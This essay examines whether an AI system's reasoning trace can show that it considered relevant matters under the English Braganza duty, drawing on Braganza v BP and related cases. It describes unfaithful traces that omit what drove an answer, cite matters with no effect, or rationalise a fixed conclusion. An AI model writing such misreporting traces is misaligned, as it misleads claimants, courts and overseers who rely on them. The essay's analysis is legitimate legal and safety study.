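# Reasoning traces as evidence that an AI system considered the relevant matters

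## The duty to consider relevant matters, and the reasoning AI systems write down

Many contracts let one party make a choice or form an opinion that affects both parties. For example, an employer decides how large a bonus to pay, a lender decides whether a borrower may sell a mortgaged hotel, or an insurer decides whether a death was an accident. This power is called a contractual discretion. English courts will not remake the decision, but they often read an unwritten term into the contract about how the party must decide. In its fullest form, the term requires the party to consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015), and lawyers now call the obligation the Braganza duty.

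A court enforcing the duty has to find out what the decision-maker considered. When the decision-maker is a person, the court reads their emails and minutes and hears them cross-examined. When a company gives the decision to an AI system built on a language model, the obvious place to look is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes on the way to its answer. Experiments have shown that a trace can omit what drove the answer or cite matters that had no effect on it, though it often reads like a careful memorandum. As of December 2026, no English judgment appears to have applied the Braganza duty to a reasoning trace, so any argument about one has to start from cases about people.

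### The missing engineer

Renford Braganza was chief engineer of the *British Unity*, a BP oil tanker. He disappeared in the middle of the North Atlantic some time between one and seven in the morning on 11 May 2009. Nobody saw him go overboard or knows why he did.

Mr Braganza's contract gave his widow a death benefit of three times his salary, which came to US$230,265. Clause 7.6.3 removed the benefit if, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", the death resulted from his wilful act, default or misconduct. Because the clause depended on BP's opinion, the courts had to decide whether BP was entitled to form that opinion. This was separate from the question of what had happened to him, on which the trial judge could make no finding.

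BP had set up a five-person team to investigate, mainly to see whether its safety systems needed changing. After about four months and several drafts of its report, the team concluded that suicide was the most likely explanation. It relied on six points, including lapses in Mr Braganza's record-keeping, the withdrawal of a bonus he had expected, and emails in which Mrs Braganza worried about his state of mind. Mr Sullivan, the general manager of the BP company that employed the ship's officers, read the report, made no further enquiries and refused the benefit.

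Mrs Braganza won at trial, lost in the Court of Appeal and won again in the UK Supreme Court by three to two. According to the court's press summary, Lady Hale gave the lead judgment, Lord Hodge and Lord Kerr agreed with her, and Lord Neuberger and Lord Wilson dissented.

The majority found several gaps in BP's reasoning. The crew had planned weather-dependent engine work for that morning, and Mr Braganza had spent the previous evening discussing the forecast with the ship's master. He had a good reason to go on deck and look at the sea, and might have been careless at the railings. Suicide is also improbable in itself, and more so for a devout Roman Catholic with no history of mental illness, so an employer needed cogent evidence before finding it. Mr Sullivan had not asked himself whether he had such evidence, and Lady Hale called the six points "straws in the wind". No one had asked Mrs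 Braganza what her emails meant.

### The two limbs

BP argued that a court could set aside its decision only if no reasonable employer could have reached it. Mrs Braganza argued that BP also had to consider the relevant matters when making it.

Both arguments came from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation*, a Court of Appeal decision of the 1940s. *Braganza*, an Oxford thesis on the case (Illsley 2022), recounts that a local authority had licensed a cinema group to open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen. The group challenged the condition as unreasonable and lost. Lord Greene explained that a court could ask whether the authority had considered matters it ought to have ignored, or neglected matters it ought to have considered. Even if the authority had done neither, the court could still intervene if the conclusion was so unreasonable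 that no reasonable authority could have reached it.

Lady Hale separated the two limbs of the test at paragraph 24 of her judgment. Under the process limb, the court asks whether the decision-maker took the right matters into account. Under the outcome limb, it asks whether, even so, "the result is so outrageous that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it". The limbs can overlap. Lord Greene's example was a teacher dismissed for having red hair, which involves both an irrelevant consideration and an absurd result.

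*Wednesbury* concerned a public body, and courts extended its test to private contracts gradually. In *The Vainqueur José* (1979), Mocatta J applied it to a decision by a shipowners' insurance club. Later judges were more cautious and tended to say only that a party must not use its discretion arbitrarily, capriciously or unreasonably. Rix LJ drew the cases together in *Socimer International Bank v Standard Bank London* (2008), a dispute about how a bank had valued hard-to-sell assets after its counterparty defaulted. He said that honesty, good faith and genuineness limit the discretion, as does the need to avoid arbitrariness, capriciousness, perversity and irrationality. The requirement of genuineness is relevant to written reasons because it suggests that a party who gives reasons must really have held them. Lord Sumption made a similar point in *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), a case on a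 different subject, when he described rationality as a minimum standard for a person's mental processes that requires a logical connection between the evidence and the "ostensible reasons" for the decision.

None of these contract cases had directly decided whether both limbs applied. Lady Hale held that they did. She reasoned that if a decision-maker must exclude extraneous matters for the process to be rational, it must also consider obviously relevant ones. She added that a judge who looks only at the outcome is more likely to substitute her own decision for that of the party entitled to decide under the contract, which still explains why courts examine the process. The dissenters agreed with her on the test. Lord Neuberger disagreed with the majority about how to apply it, because he thought the investigation was thorough and the evidence good enough.

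BP lost on the process limb, although no judge was prepared to call its decision perverse. Lady Hale said at paragraph 42 that nobody suggested the decision was arbitrary, capricious or perverse, but that it was unreasonable because it had been "formed without taking relevant matters into account". In the same paragraph she also said that the team's report was not cogent enough to support a finding of suicide. Lord Hodge gave both grounds together, seeing neither sufficient evidence nor any sign that BP had considered a careless accident. A party with stronger evidence might therefore have won despite the same gap in its reasoning.

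### When the duty applies

The duty does not apply to many contractual powers. The courts distinguish a discretion from an absolute right, such as an unqualified right to end the contract. In a passage that later judges repeat, Jackson LJ said that a party with a discretion has to assess something or pick one of several options, with both sides' interests in mind. A party with an absolute right may use it for any reason or none, so a court that implied a duty to be rational would contradict what the parties wrote.

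The two are hard to tell apart, even when a contract uses the word "discretion". Mishcon de Reya's *When will a contractual discretion attract a Braganza duty?* (2026) describes a June 2026 Commercial Court decision, *CIT v SpiceJet*. An airline behind on its rent had agreed to hand back two Boeing aircraft on easier terms. If the airline broke the new agreement, the lessor could "at [its] discretion" treat it as void and go back to the original leases. The court implied no Braganza duty. The lessor was deciding how long to be patient with a party in default, and did not have to weigh the airline's interests against its own.

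Courts have recently reached different results in lending cases. In 2025 the High Court refused to imply the duty where a lender was enforcing its security (Mayer Brown, 2026), but a June 2024 decision subjected a margin call, a demand for more collateral, to a duty of rationality (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Banking Litigation Notes*). Termination rights could also come within the duty if later courts follow Lord Leggatt's remarks in *Tesco v USDAW* (2024), which were not part of the reasons for the decision. He saw no reason in principle why a power to alter the parties' legal relationship should be free of constraint, and thought it irrelevant whether the power offered a range of options or only a yes or no (Linklaters, *A Decade of Braganza*). Wilken (2026), in *A Constraint on or Protection from the Exercise of Contractual Discretions?*, treats this as a continuing debate between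 Lord Leggatt and Lord Sales.

Even where the duty applies, a court may decline to examine how a decision was made. Lord Hodge allowed for this in *Braganza*, where he said that courts should address both limbs for "at least some" contractual decisions and stressed that employment is a relationship of trust. In *LBIE v ExxonMobil* (2016), an arm of ExxonMobil had lent Lehman Brothers' London company US$250 million against securities, and had to value them when Lehman collapsed. Travers Smith, the law firm that acted for Lehman, says the court expressly rejected scrutiny of the decision-making process as inappropriate to a deal of that kind. Snowden J took a similar view in the High Court in *Lehman Brothers Finance AG v Klaus Tschira Stiftung GmbH* (2019), about the sum due when a derivatives contract ended early. In a passage Travers Smith quotes, he said the court should not "readily become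 involved in a detailed assessment" of whether the party had considered every relevant factor and ignored every irrelevant one. Such an assessment would invite challenges, and the parties to these contracts want a quick and certain figure.

A court that has declined to review the process may still use the record of it to help assess the outcome. In the *ExxonMobil* judgment, when the judge considered a 40% discount that the lender had applied to bonds it could not sell, he consulted transcripts of what its staff had said that week. One manager had remarked that "40% is definitely not reasonable". ExxonMobil objected that he was talking about selling the bonds, not valuing them, but the judge thought the remark must have some relevance to valuation too.

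Other courts have gone further. In *Watson v Watchfinder* (2017), a company's board refused to let the holders of a share option exercise it. The court held that the board had breached the duty. According to Linklaters, the grounds included the lack of any real discussion and a mistaken idea of what the option was for. In *Tribe v Elborne Mitchell LLP* (2021), a retired solicitor challenged his share of his firm's profits in the High Court. The firm's senior partner had recommended how to divide a discretionary fund, and the partners had then voted. The judge held that the senior partner, in making the recommendation, and the partners, in voting, had to consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. But he declined to be "fairly rigorous" about it, because partners who choose a discretionary system must expect to differ over merit. The claim failed, according to 4 Stone Buildings,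 the chambers that represented the firm.

*Macdonald Hotels Limited & Anor v Bank of Scotland PLC*, a 2025 Commercial Court judgment, is sometimes put in the same group but only partly belongs there. The hotel company needed the bank's approval to sell or charge certain hotels, and argued that the bank had to consider all relevant matters before refusing. The judge agreed that the power was a discretion and that a term had to be implied, but the term he implied was narrow. The bank could put its own interests first and had no duty to balance them against the borrower's. It could not refuse for reasons unconnected with what it saw as its commercial interests, or where no reasonable lender in its position could have refused. "No other qualification is necessary," he wrote. The bank won on every claim after a six-week trial, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Commercial Court dismisses bad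 faith claims against Bank of Scotland* (2025).

Under a term like that, the court must still find out why the bank really refused, but it doesn't have to check that the bank considered everything relevant. So a lender who acts from an improper motive is in breach, but one who forgets something relevant is probably not, unless no reasonable lender could have reached that result.

The duty depends on the kind of decision as well as the kind of contract. Illsley finds that courts are much more willing to impose it, and apply it more strictly, when a party only has to decide whether a fact is true than when it has a broad power to act or not. Lord Hodge explained why in *Braganza*: a court has little to test in a decision about a bonus, which calls for a judgment of quality, but is well placed to review a finding that a man killed himself. Many of the decisions a company might give to a language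 model are findings of fact, such as whether an illness began before an insurance policy did or whether a customer's trades broke a platform's rules.

A reasoning trace matters little to a court confined to the outcome limb, because the court can compare the result with the evidence and ask whether any reasonable party could have reached it. The trace becomes important when the process limb applies, or when the implied term depends on the party's real reasons. In those cases, how the trace was produced matters a good deal.

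### How a language model produces its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model writes everything this way.

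A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer. Developers first obtained traces by instructing models to think step by step. They now also train models to produce them. The model attempts many problems, a grader marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever tendencies produced good marks.

A little notation helps to show what the trace can and cannot do. Let *q* stand for everything the system receives, including its instructions and the case file, *r* for the trace and *a* for the answer. The probability that the system writes a particular trace and then gives a particular answer is

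P(*r*, *a* | *q*) = P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

where the upright bar means "given". The last factor is the probability of the answer given both the file and the trace.

The model reads its written steps, *r*, when it produces an answer, so they can shape that answer, and on some tasks the model could hardly do without them. Each run of the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers of calculation, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it must produce a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the next run can read the result and continue from it. Suppose an insurance claim is in time only if the insured gave notice within thirty days of the end of a waiting period. A model may write out the date the waiting period ended, then the deadline, then its conclusion. If someone altered the written deadline and let the model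 continue, the conclusion would often change too. In that case the trace is part of how the model reached its decision, unlike a letter of reasons drafted the following week.

But *q* appears in the same factor, so something in the file can affect the answer directly, even if the trace never mentions it. In each run, the layers turn the text into long lists of numbers and combine them repeatedly, but the reader sees only a single token. Later runs can use the stored numbers as well as the visible words. A claimant's surname or postcode can therefore make "decline" a little more probable while the trace discusses only the medical evidence.

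The same surname can also affect the answer less directly, through P(*r* | *q*), by changing which considerations the model writes down and in what tone. The reasoning may then lead logically to a refusal, and the answer may depend on that reasoning, even though the surname that steered it does not appear in the trace. In the extreme case, known as post-hoc rationalisation, the answer is already fixed when the model begins to write, and the trace only supports it.

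A model produces its reasoning trace in the same way as it produces its answer, and no part of this process copies the internal calculation into words. Training does not by itself make the trace match that calculation. A grader that marks only final answers rewards traces that lead to good answers, whether or not they mention everything that influenced the answer.

### Where the faults of a trace meet the faults of a decision

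A trace is faithful if its account of what influenced the answer is correct. Here a matter influenced the answer if changing it would have changed the answer or how often the system gave that answer. Faithfulness is separate from quality, so a trace that reads "I refuse because the claimant has red hair" may be faithful, while a well-argued review of the evidence may not be.

A trace can be incomplete, unsound, or both. It is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not.

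Suppose an employer today gave the *Braganza* file to a language model and asked whether the death resulted from a wilful act. The model answers that it did, and its trace discusses the emails, the record-keeping and the lost bonus. Suppose too that the file mentions what the benefit would cost the company, and that with a smaller figure the model would usually have found the cause of death uncertain. The cost of the benefit is irrelevant to how the man died, yet it affected the decision. The trace does not mention this influence, so someone who checked it line by line would find only proper considerations.

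Suppose instead that the trace contains a paragraph on the weather. The paragraph covers the work planned for the morning and the possibility that the engineer went on deck to look at the sea, and it includes a statement that the conclusion gives weight to this possibility. If the model would have reached the same answer just as often with every reference to the weather removed from the file, or with a violent storm in place of a moderating swell, the paragraph did not affect the answer. The trace is then unsound, and it hides the same fault for which BP lost, the neglect of a relevant matter. A judge could see this gap in the BP investigators' reasoning, but it may seldom show in a language model's prose, because models are good at listing the considerations that a careful person would mention.

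That second match is looser than the first. The law allows a person to consider a point properly and conclude that it changes nothing. A trace that recorded this conclusion about the weather would not be unsound, because it would not present the weather as an influence on the decision. The difficulty arises when a trace presents a matter as an influence although it had no effect.

Both faults can also make a lawful decision look unlawful. The weather evidence may have affected the model's decision without appearing in the trace, which would then wrongly suggest that the model ignored it. Or the trace may dwell on the engineer's nationality even though it had no effect on the result. A claimant who used either trace to prove a breach would be relying on a document that misreports the decision, as would an employer who used a polished trace to prove compliance.

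How much each fault matters depends on the term the court implies. Under the full *Braganza* test, relying on an irrelevant matter that the trace hides can be a breach, and so can neglecting a relevant matter that the trace falsely indicates was considered. Under the narrow term in *Macdonald Hotels*, a borrower probably suffers no legal wrong if the lender's trace falsely indicates that the borrower's position was weighed, because the lender never had to weigh it. A trace that conceals a reason unconnected with the lender's own business would be central to the claim.

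## What must be shown: what counts as considering a matter, and who must do it

A record of a decision can show that information about a matter, such as the weather on the morning Mr Braganza disappeared, was available to the decision-maker, that they mentioned it, that they weighed it, or that it changed the result. Weighing a matter means asking what it implies for the question being decided. A court applying the process limb mainly wants to know whether the decision-maker did this. A reasoning trace is decent evidence that a matter was available to the system and that the system mentioned it, but much weaker evidence that the system weighed it or that it changed the result.

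### Having the facts and discussing them

BP's team had the facts after interviewing 54 witnesses and looking at hundreds of documents, but it still wrote in its first draft that it could find no work-related reason for him to be outside.

Mrs Braganza challenged the refusal, and in July 2011 the team produced a second report, which also discussed the weather. The team described the conditions as good for the mid-Atlantic, and reasoned that Mr Braganza had no need to check them because the master or the chief officer would do that from the bridge. Mr Sullivan considered this report and kept to his decision. A search of the file for the word "weather" would have found many mentions.

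Lord Hodge, in the UK Supreme Court, thought BP had still not addressed the right question. The second report mostly answered Mrs Braganza's suggestions that the sea had washed her husband overboard or that he had slipped as the ship rolled. Lord Hodge could find no sign that the team had asked whether her husband was careless at the railings, or had noticed that carelessness would probably leave no evidence. BP should therefore have considered a narrower matter than "the weather". Someone checking a trace to see whether a system considered a matter has to define the matter just as narrowly, because a trace can discuss the general topic without addressing the specific question.

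The duty Lady Hale describes at paragraph 29 covers only considerations that are "obviously relevant to the decision in question". She adopted Mocatta J's warning that a lay body need not carry out the almost microscopic investigation that a lawsuit demands. The court decides what is obviously relevant, largely by looking at the purpose of the power. In *Gan Insurance v Tai Ping* (2001), for example, reinsurers could withhold approval when the company they reinsured wanted to settle a claim. Mance LJ said they had to consider the facts of that claim and ignore anything wholly extraneous to the reinsurance. Australian judges take a similar approach to statutes. Under *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), a decision-maker with an open-ended statutory discretion must consider a particular matter only if that follows from the subject matter,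 scope and purpose of the Act.

Judges can disagree about what is obvious. In the Court of Appeal, Longmore LJ thought that overlooking a work-related reason to go on deck could not make BP's opinion unreasonable, since nobody had explained how Mr Braganza could then have fallen overboard. The Supreme Court majority thought the possibility of an accident was important enough to decide the case. A company that delegates such decisions to a language model will therefore not always know in advance which matters a court will require it to consider. It does know that omitting a marginal point is not a breach, and that a trace covering many marginal points does not make up for omitting an essential one.

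### Weight

Once a party has considered a relevant matter, that party decides how much weight to give it. Lord Hoffmann gave the best-known English statement of this rule in *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), a planning case. He said that an authority that has regard to every material consideration may give any of them whatever weight it thinks fit, or no weight at all, provided it does not act irrationally. No judge in *Braganza* stated the rule in those terms, but it fits Lady Hale's concern that courts should not substitute their own decisions for those of the contracting party.

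The decision-maker can also choose how to evaluate a matter. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), a New Zealander with convictions for violence challenged the cancellation of his Australian visa. He argued that the minister had to determine how likely he was to reoffend, or else find that any possibility of reoffending was unacceptable. The judges rejected this as too prescriptive, because the minister had to consider the risk of harm but did not have to evaluate it in any particular way. By the same reasoning, a trace need not contain a score for each factor or a formal balancing exercise.

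Tom Whittaker, a solicitor, suggests in *Can Machine Learning and black box systems properly exercise contractual discretion?* (Society for Computers and Law, 2023) that companies using machine learning should ask whether relevant factors received "appropriate weight". This is sensible internal advice, but it overstates what a court would examine, unless "appropriate" means only "not irrational".

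*Braganza* comes close to a rule about weight when it requires cogent evidence for a finding of suicide. Lady Hale said that an employer must have that requirement "clearly in mind". The Court of Appeal had thought it unrealistic to expect a manager like Mr Sullivan to direct himself in this way. Lady Hale replied that employers have to know a good deal of employment law anyway, and that a finding of suicide would deprive a family of a contractual right. So in some cases a party must consider how strong its evidence needs to be, as well as what the evidence is. A company could include that requirement in the text it gives a language model, and the model would very likely repeat it, but neither fact would show that the model needed stronger evidence to reach a finding of suicide.

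The rule on weight also makes a failure to consider something harder to prove. If a system still finds suicide after someone removes the weather from the file, it may have ignored the weather, or it may have considered that the death might have been an accident and found the other evidence overwhelming, as a careful person might. One way to tell these apart is to see what the system finds when the evidence for an accident is much stronger. If it still finds suicide when the file includes a broken railing and a witness who saw the engineer leaning out to look at the swell, it is hard to say that it considered an accident at all.

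### When the effect on the result matters

For a relevant matter, then, a claimant does not have to show that considering it would have changed the decision, and a defendant does not have to show that it did. For an irrelevant matter, the complaint is that it influenced the decision. A manager may know what a death benefit will cost, and even write the figure down, without doing anything wrong.

In *Folau*, for example, the minister began his reasons by saying he was mindful that Australia has a sovereign right to decide which non-citizens of "character concern" may stay. Mr Folau's lawyers argued that this was irrelevant. The trial judge disagreed, and added that even an irrelevant remark would not have invalidated the decision, because it had not led the minister to cancel the visa. The appeal judges upheld both points. A claimant who finds an improper consideration in a reasoning trace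 has the same difficulty, since its appearance in the text does not prove that it had any effect.

The result matters again once a claimant has proved an error. Lady Hale said that a slight misdirection would not count, at least if it were clear that the decision would have been the same without it. Lord Neuberger thought it "fanciful" that correcting the smaller mistakes in BP's reports could have led the team to a different conclusion. This question of materiality is easy to confuse with whether the party considered the matter at all, because both involve imagining the decision made under different conditions. But a court asking about materiality imagines a decision-maker who makes no error, while a person who changes a fact in the file and reruns the system to see whether it considered that fact is still using the same decision-maker, with the same faults.

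### A standard for the mind

Lord Sumption's description of rationality as a standard for "mental processes" comes closest, in these cases, to explaining what considering involves. He gave it in *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case about harassment. Mr Willoughby had fallen out with Mr Hayes, who managed the company Mr Willoughby had worked for, and spent years accusing him of fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion. One official estimated that Mr Willoughby exchanged at least 400 communications with the Official Receiver, who investigates insolvencies. The authorities looked into the allegations and found nothing in them. Mr Willoughby relied on a statutory defence for people who act for the purpose of preventing or detecting crime, and the trial judge accepted that he sincerely believed his allegations.

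Lord Sumption held that sincerity was not enough to establish that purpose. A person must have "sufficiently applied his mind to the matter" and thought rationally about the material suggesting a crime. Mr Willoughby had stopped doing so by the time the Official Receiver had examined the bank records and accounted for the money. In the trial judge's words, his belief that Mr Hayes was guilty "now precedes rather than follows any objective assessment", which is a fair description of post-hoc rationalisation. The ruling suggests that a court would not accept reasons composed to support a fixed conclusion as evidence of real consideration, even if the person who gave them believed them.

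*Hayes* should not carry too much weight in a contract case, though. Lord Sumption mentioned contractual discretions only for comparison. He called his test "not a demanding test" and said he was not talking about the broader categories of *Wednesbury* unreasonableness. He was also describing a man, so he did not have to decide whether "mental processes" means the processes of a mind or means that the conclusion has to come from the evidence. A language model working alone might satisfy the second standard but may never satisfy the first.

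Australian public law has a stricter account. In July 1994 Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, made a declaration that blocked the building of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years. The statute required him first to consider an expert's report and all of the more than 400 representations attached to it. The representations reached his Canberra office on a Friday morning, but he was in Sydney, and he made the declaration at about 11.15 the next day. Apart from two documents faxed to him, he had not seen them. An adviser, who had not read them all herself, told him that the report reflected their contents.

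In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia held that a minister had not considered the representations made to him. Black CJ said that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Staff could sort the representations, group identical ones and summarise technical material. But the minister could not rely on an adviser's opinion that another document adequately reflected the representations, and he had to look for himself at those that made their point with photographs. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, quotes the other two judges in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025). Burchett J said that the minister had to apply his own mind to the issues and could not simply adopt other people's assessment of what the material was worth. Kiefel J said that a minister who read only a summary would be considering someone else's view of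 the representations, though she left the minister free to give the representations whatever weight he thought appropriate.

*Tickner* does not bind an English court deciding a contract case, because it is a foreign decision about a particular Act. That Act expressly required the minister to consider the representations and did not let him delegate the task, and Black CJ relied on both features. Even in Australia, a minister can often work from a summary, as *Peko-Wallsend* shows. An English judge might borrow the phrase "active intellectual process" to describe genuine consideration. But Lady Hale suggested in *Braganza* that most contracting parties may not have to meet the standards expected of a modern state, which weakens the argument that an English company must meet the standard in *Tickner*.

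### Adopting someone else's reasons

Mr Braganza's contract let BP choose who would form its opinion. BP chose Mr Sullivan, who took his view from the investigators' report. Lady Hale thought he should not simply have accepted the report, because the investigators had a different purpose. Their recommendations about supporting officers with money or emotional troubles made sense whether or not Mr Braganza had killed himself, but Mr Sullivan had to decide whether the evidence justified a positive finding of suicide.

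Lord Neuberger disagreed. He said the team could only have named suicide as the most likely cause by weighing the evidence for it, and its reasons for doing so made no difference. In his view, once Mr Sullivan was satisfied that the investigation was thorough and agreed with its conclusion, it would be close to absurd to make him carry out another. But even Lord Neuberger said Mr Sullivan was not entitled "unthinkingly" to adopt the team's view and had to form his own opinion. On either approach, a manager may rely on a report but must do some thinking of his own.

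A manager who reads a language model's assessment, checks it against the file and agrees with it could rely on Lord Neuberger's reasoning. Lady Hale's criticism would apply to a manager who adopts the answer to a different question from the one he must decide. For example, an insurer might use a model to score claims for signs of fraud so that its investigators know where to look first. A manager who then refuses a claim because its score is high repeats Mr Sullivan's mistake, even if the reasoning behind the score is good.

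If a report leaves something out, the decision-maker who relies on it has also failed to consider it. Teare J, the trial judge in *Braganza*, said that the investigation team "and hence" Mr Sullivan had failed to consider that the engineer might have gone to check the weather. *Peko-Wallsend* contains a similar rule for ministers, who may rely on a departmental summary unless it omits a material fact that they have to consider.

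*Folau* shows how hard it can be to prove that a person adopted reasons without thinking. The minister had signed his department's draft reasons without changing them. His lawyers had failed to dispute a formal notice properly, so the court treated him as admitting that he had done the same in every visa refusal and cancellation he had personally decided over about fifteen months. Mr Folau's lawyers argued that the drafts could not have matched the minister's own thinking every time by coincidence. Two of the three judges called the practice a cause for concern and said the minister could not rubber-stamp a draft, but had to decide that it accurately reflected his own reasons before adopting it.

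Mr Folau still lost. The minister had received all the papers, had chosen to decide the case personally and had signed a statement that the attached reasons were his. Unlike in *Carrascalao*, there was no evidence that the minister lacked the time to read the material. Mr Folau had the burden of proof, and the pattern of unchanged drafts was not enough to meet it.

An English company that gives its managers AI-written drafts to sign might be in a weaker position than the minister. BP accepted that it had to show its opinion was reasonable. The trial judge had put that burden on BP because the suicide clause was an exception to a benefit BP otherwise owed. Where the company bears the burden, a manager's signature on an unchanged draft may not prove much unless he can explain how he reached the same view. The trace is evidence of how the model arrived at the draft, but not of what the manager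 considered, particularly if he never read the trace.

### When no person decides

Some companies will let the system decide without anyone reading the file. An Australian tax case raises the possibility that the outcome would not legally count as a decision.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich relied on it to borrow the money from his bank, and paid. The tax office later cancelled only a small part of the interest. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant this payment would settle the whole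 debt. But the majority held that the tax office was free to decide again, because nobody there had reached a conclusion about the interest when the letter went out. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority required a decision to involve both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion.

Kerr J dissented. He thought the expectation that a person will reach a conclusion before a decision is issued was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", because automated systems already made many government decisions. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He also objected to letting an official disown a letter because its wording differed from what the official had been thinking.

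The majority's approach could be expensive for an English employer. Lord Neuberger said that the clause in *Braganza* required BP to pay if it could not reach a conclusion. If an AI system's output is not the company's opinion, a company that used such a system to refuse a benefit under a similar clause would have no opinion to rely on. A claimant could then win without showing any flaw in the reasoning.

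But *Pintarich* is a weak precedent for that argument. It is an Australian decision about a tax statute, and neither the official nor the computer had assessed whether to cancel the interest. The sentence about interest came from a template, and the official could not explain how it got into the letter. By contrast, a language model that works through a claim file has made an assessment of some kind, and a company that uses it to do this intends to treat the result as its own.

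A court that still wanted a human state of mind might look for it at an earlier stage. The court did this in *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a Singapore case about mistake in contracts made by trading software. The SCL article quotes its holding that, for deterministic programs, the relevant state of mind is the programmer's when writing the relevant part of the program. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so someone who writes a rule for it has in a sense decided in advance what it will do.

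Whittaker doubts that this would work for machine learning. Some of these systems give different outputs for the same input. They learn patterns from data, and nobody wrote those patterns as rules. Many people may have contributed to one system, and none of them can explain all of it. The process limb faces a more basic difficulty, which is that the programmer has never heard of the claimant. Nobody who trained or configured a model two years ago can have considered whether this engineer went on deck to look at the sea. The state of mind of the people who did that work may still be good evidence that someone built an improper aim into the system, such as keeping payouts low. The most useful witness on that point is probably the person at the company who wrote the system's instructions, since the developer who trained the underlying model may know nothing about the contract.

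### Whether reasons need a human reasoner

Pasquale argues that in many cases in public administration, a human being has to do the reasoning. One of his examples is a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to have a Google system draft rulings on benefit appeals. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the time per ruling would fall from three hours to five minutes.

1. A public body that acts against people owes them an account of how and why it did so. Simple decisions with little at stake, such as a fine for a driver filmed passing a red light, are an exception.
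2. Text that would justify the result is not enough. A legal decision should reflect authentic intellectual and emotional engagement with the case.
3. A language model predicts the next token. It has no felt experience of what a refusal means to the person who receives it, so it can only simulate engagement.
4. A person who signs the model's reasons does not supply what is missing, because the law requires decision-makers to engage with what the parties actually submitted. Pasquale relies on *Tickner* here.
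5. So, outside the simple cases, responsible human beings must do the thinking and put the reasons into words.

Much of this does not carry over to contracts. The first premise concerns what the state owes its citizens, whereas the judges in *Braganza* implied a term about how BP made its decision and did not require it to publish an account. The fourth depends on a line of cases that began with a minister whose statute made the duty personal. The second and third may have some force in employment, which is a relationship of trust, but very little when a bank must price a bond. Sympathy does not always improve a decision either. Mr Sullivan said he had not interviewed Mrs Braganza because he did not want to intrude on the family's grief, but Lady Hale thought that BP's failure to ask Mrs Braganza about her emails greatly reduced their value as evidence of suicide.

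In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) respond from within public law to an earlier argument that an AI system cannot justify decisions because it has no motives. They say that administrative law concerns the institution's justifying reasons, and that an official's private motives are as hidden as the workings of a model. People also tend to invent explanations for their own behaviour after the event. In their view, only the quality of the justifying reasons matters.

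In a contract case, the quality of the reasons given cannot be the only test. If it were, an employer who refused a benefit to save money could defend itself with a well-written letter about the evidence. Rix LJ's requirements of good faith and genuineness rule that out, as do terms like the one in *Macdonald Hotels*, under which the bank's real reason could put it in breach.

A better reply to Pasquale relies on the purpose of the contractual rule. Lady Hale explained that a party who decides something affecting both sides has a clear conflict of interest, and that the courts imply the term to stop that party abusing its power. She quoted Leggatt LJ, who said in an earlier shipping case that the essential question is always whether the party has abused the power. If the aim is to prevent abuse, a process that responds to the relevant matters and is not influenced by irrelevant ones seems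 to achieve it, even if no one experiences thinking about them. A system that did this reliably would protect the widow better than a careless manager who feels deeply for her.

This reply rests on the reasons behind the rule, and no English court appears to have accepted it. Some of the judges' language counts against it. Lady Hale wanted the employer to have the improbability of suicide "clearly in mind", and Lord Sumption wanted a person to apply his mind. But they were judging people and had no occasion to say whether anything else could meet the requirement. The reply looks strongest for commercial valuations and routine findings of fact, and weakest in employment cases like *Braganza*.

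The wording of the contract may settle who must consider the matter. A clause that depends on the opinion of a named doctor or the company's board probably requires that doctor or board to form one, and a system's output could then only help them do so. Using a system also doesn't relieve the company of the need to act in good faith. A court can still ask what the people who chose the system, wrote its instructions and acted on its answers were trying to achieve. If they set it up to refuse expensive claims, the company would have abused its power even if every trace referred only to the evidence.

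## How courts have tested the accounts of human decision-makers

A company that refuses a claim for a bad reason will rarely put that reason in writing, so judges are used to checking whether the reasons people give are the real ones. They compare the final written reasons with earlier drafts, check them against emails and timestamps, and hear a barrister question the decision-maker.

### The drafts in *Braganza*

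The first draft of the BP investigators' report did not mention suicide. The team named it as the most likely explanation only after exchanges with BP's legal department. As the UK Supreme Court recounts, the trial judge, Teare J, found that the team had always felt suicide was the likeliest explanation. He rejected the suggestion of a "fundamental shift" between the versions, although the sequence could make it look as though lawyers had supplied the one finding that would save BP from paying the death benefit. He inferred from the team's initial reluctance to name suicide only that it was "not clearly proven in the minds of the team".

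The sentence in the first draft about finding no work-related reason for Mr Braganza to be outside did BP more harm. People rarely record that they have overlooked something, so a court usually has to infer it from the lack of any mention in the record. Here the investigators had written down a belief they could hardly have held if they had considered the weather, and Teare J relied on it in finding that they had not.

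Other judges read the same reports differently. In the Court of Appeal, Longmore LJ disagreed that the team had ignored innocent reasons for being on deck. Lord Neuberger thought the team had considered an accident very unlikely, even if Mr Braganza had gone outside. When a writer says little about a possibility, a reader often can't tell whether the writer dismissed it or never thought of it. A judge who searches a reasoning trace for omissions will have the same trouble.

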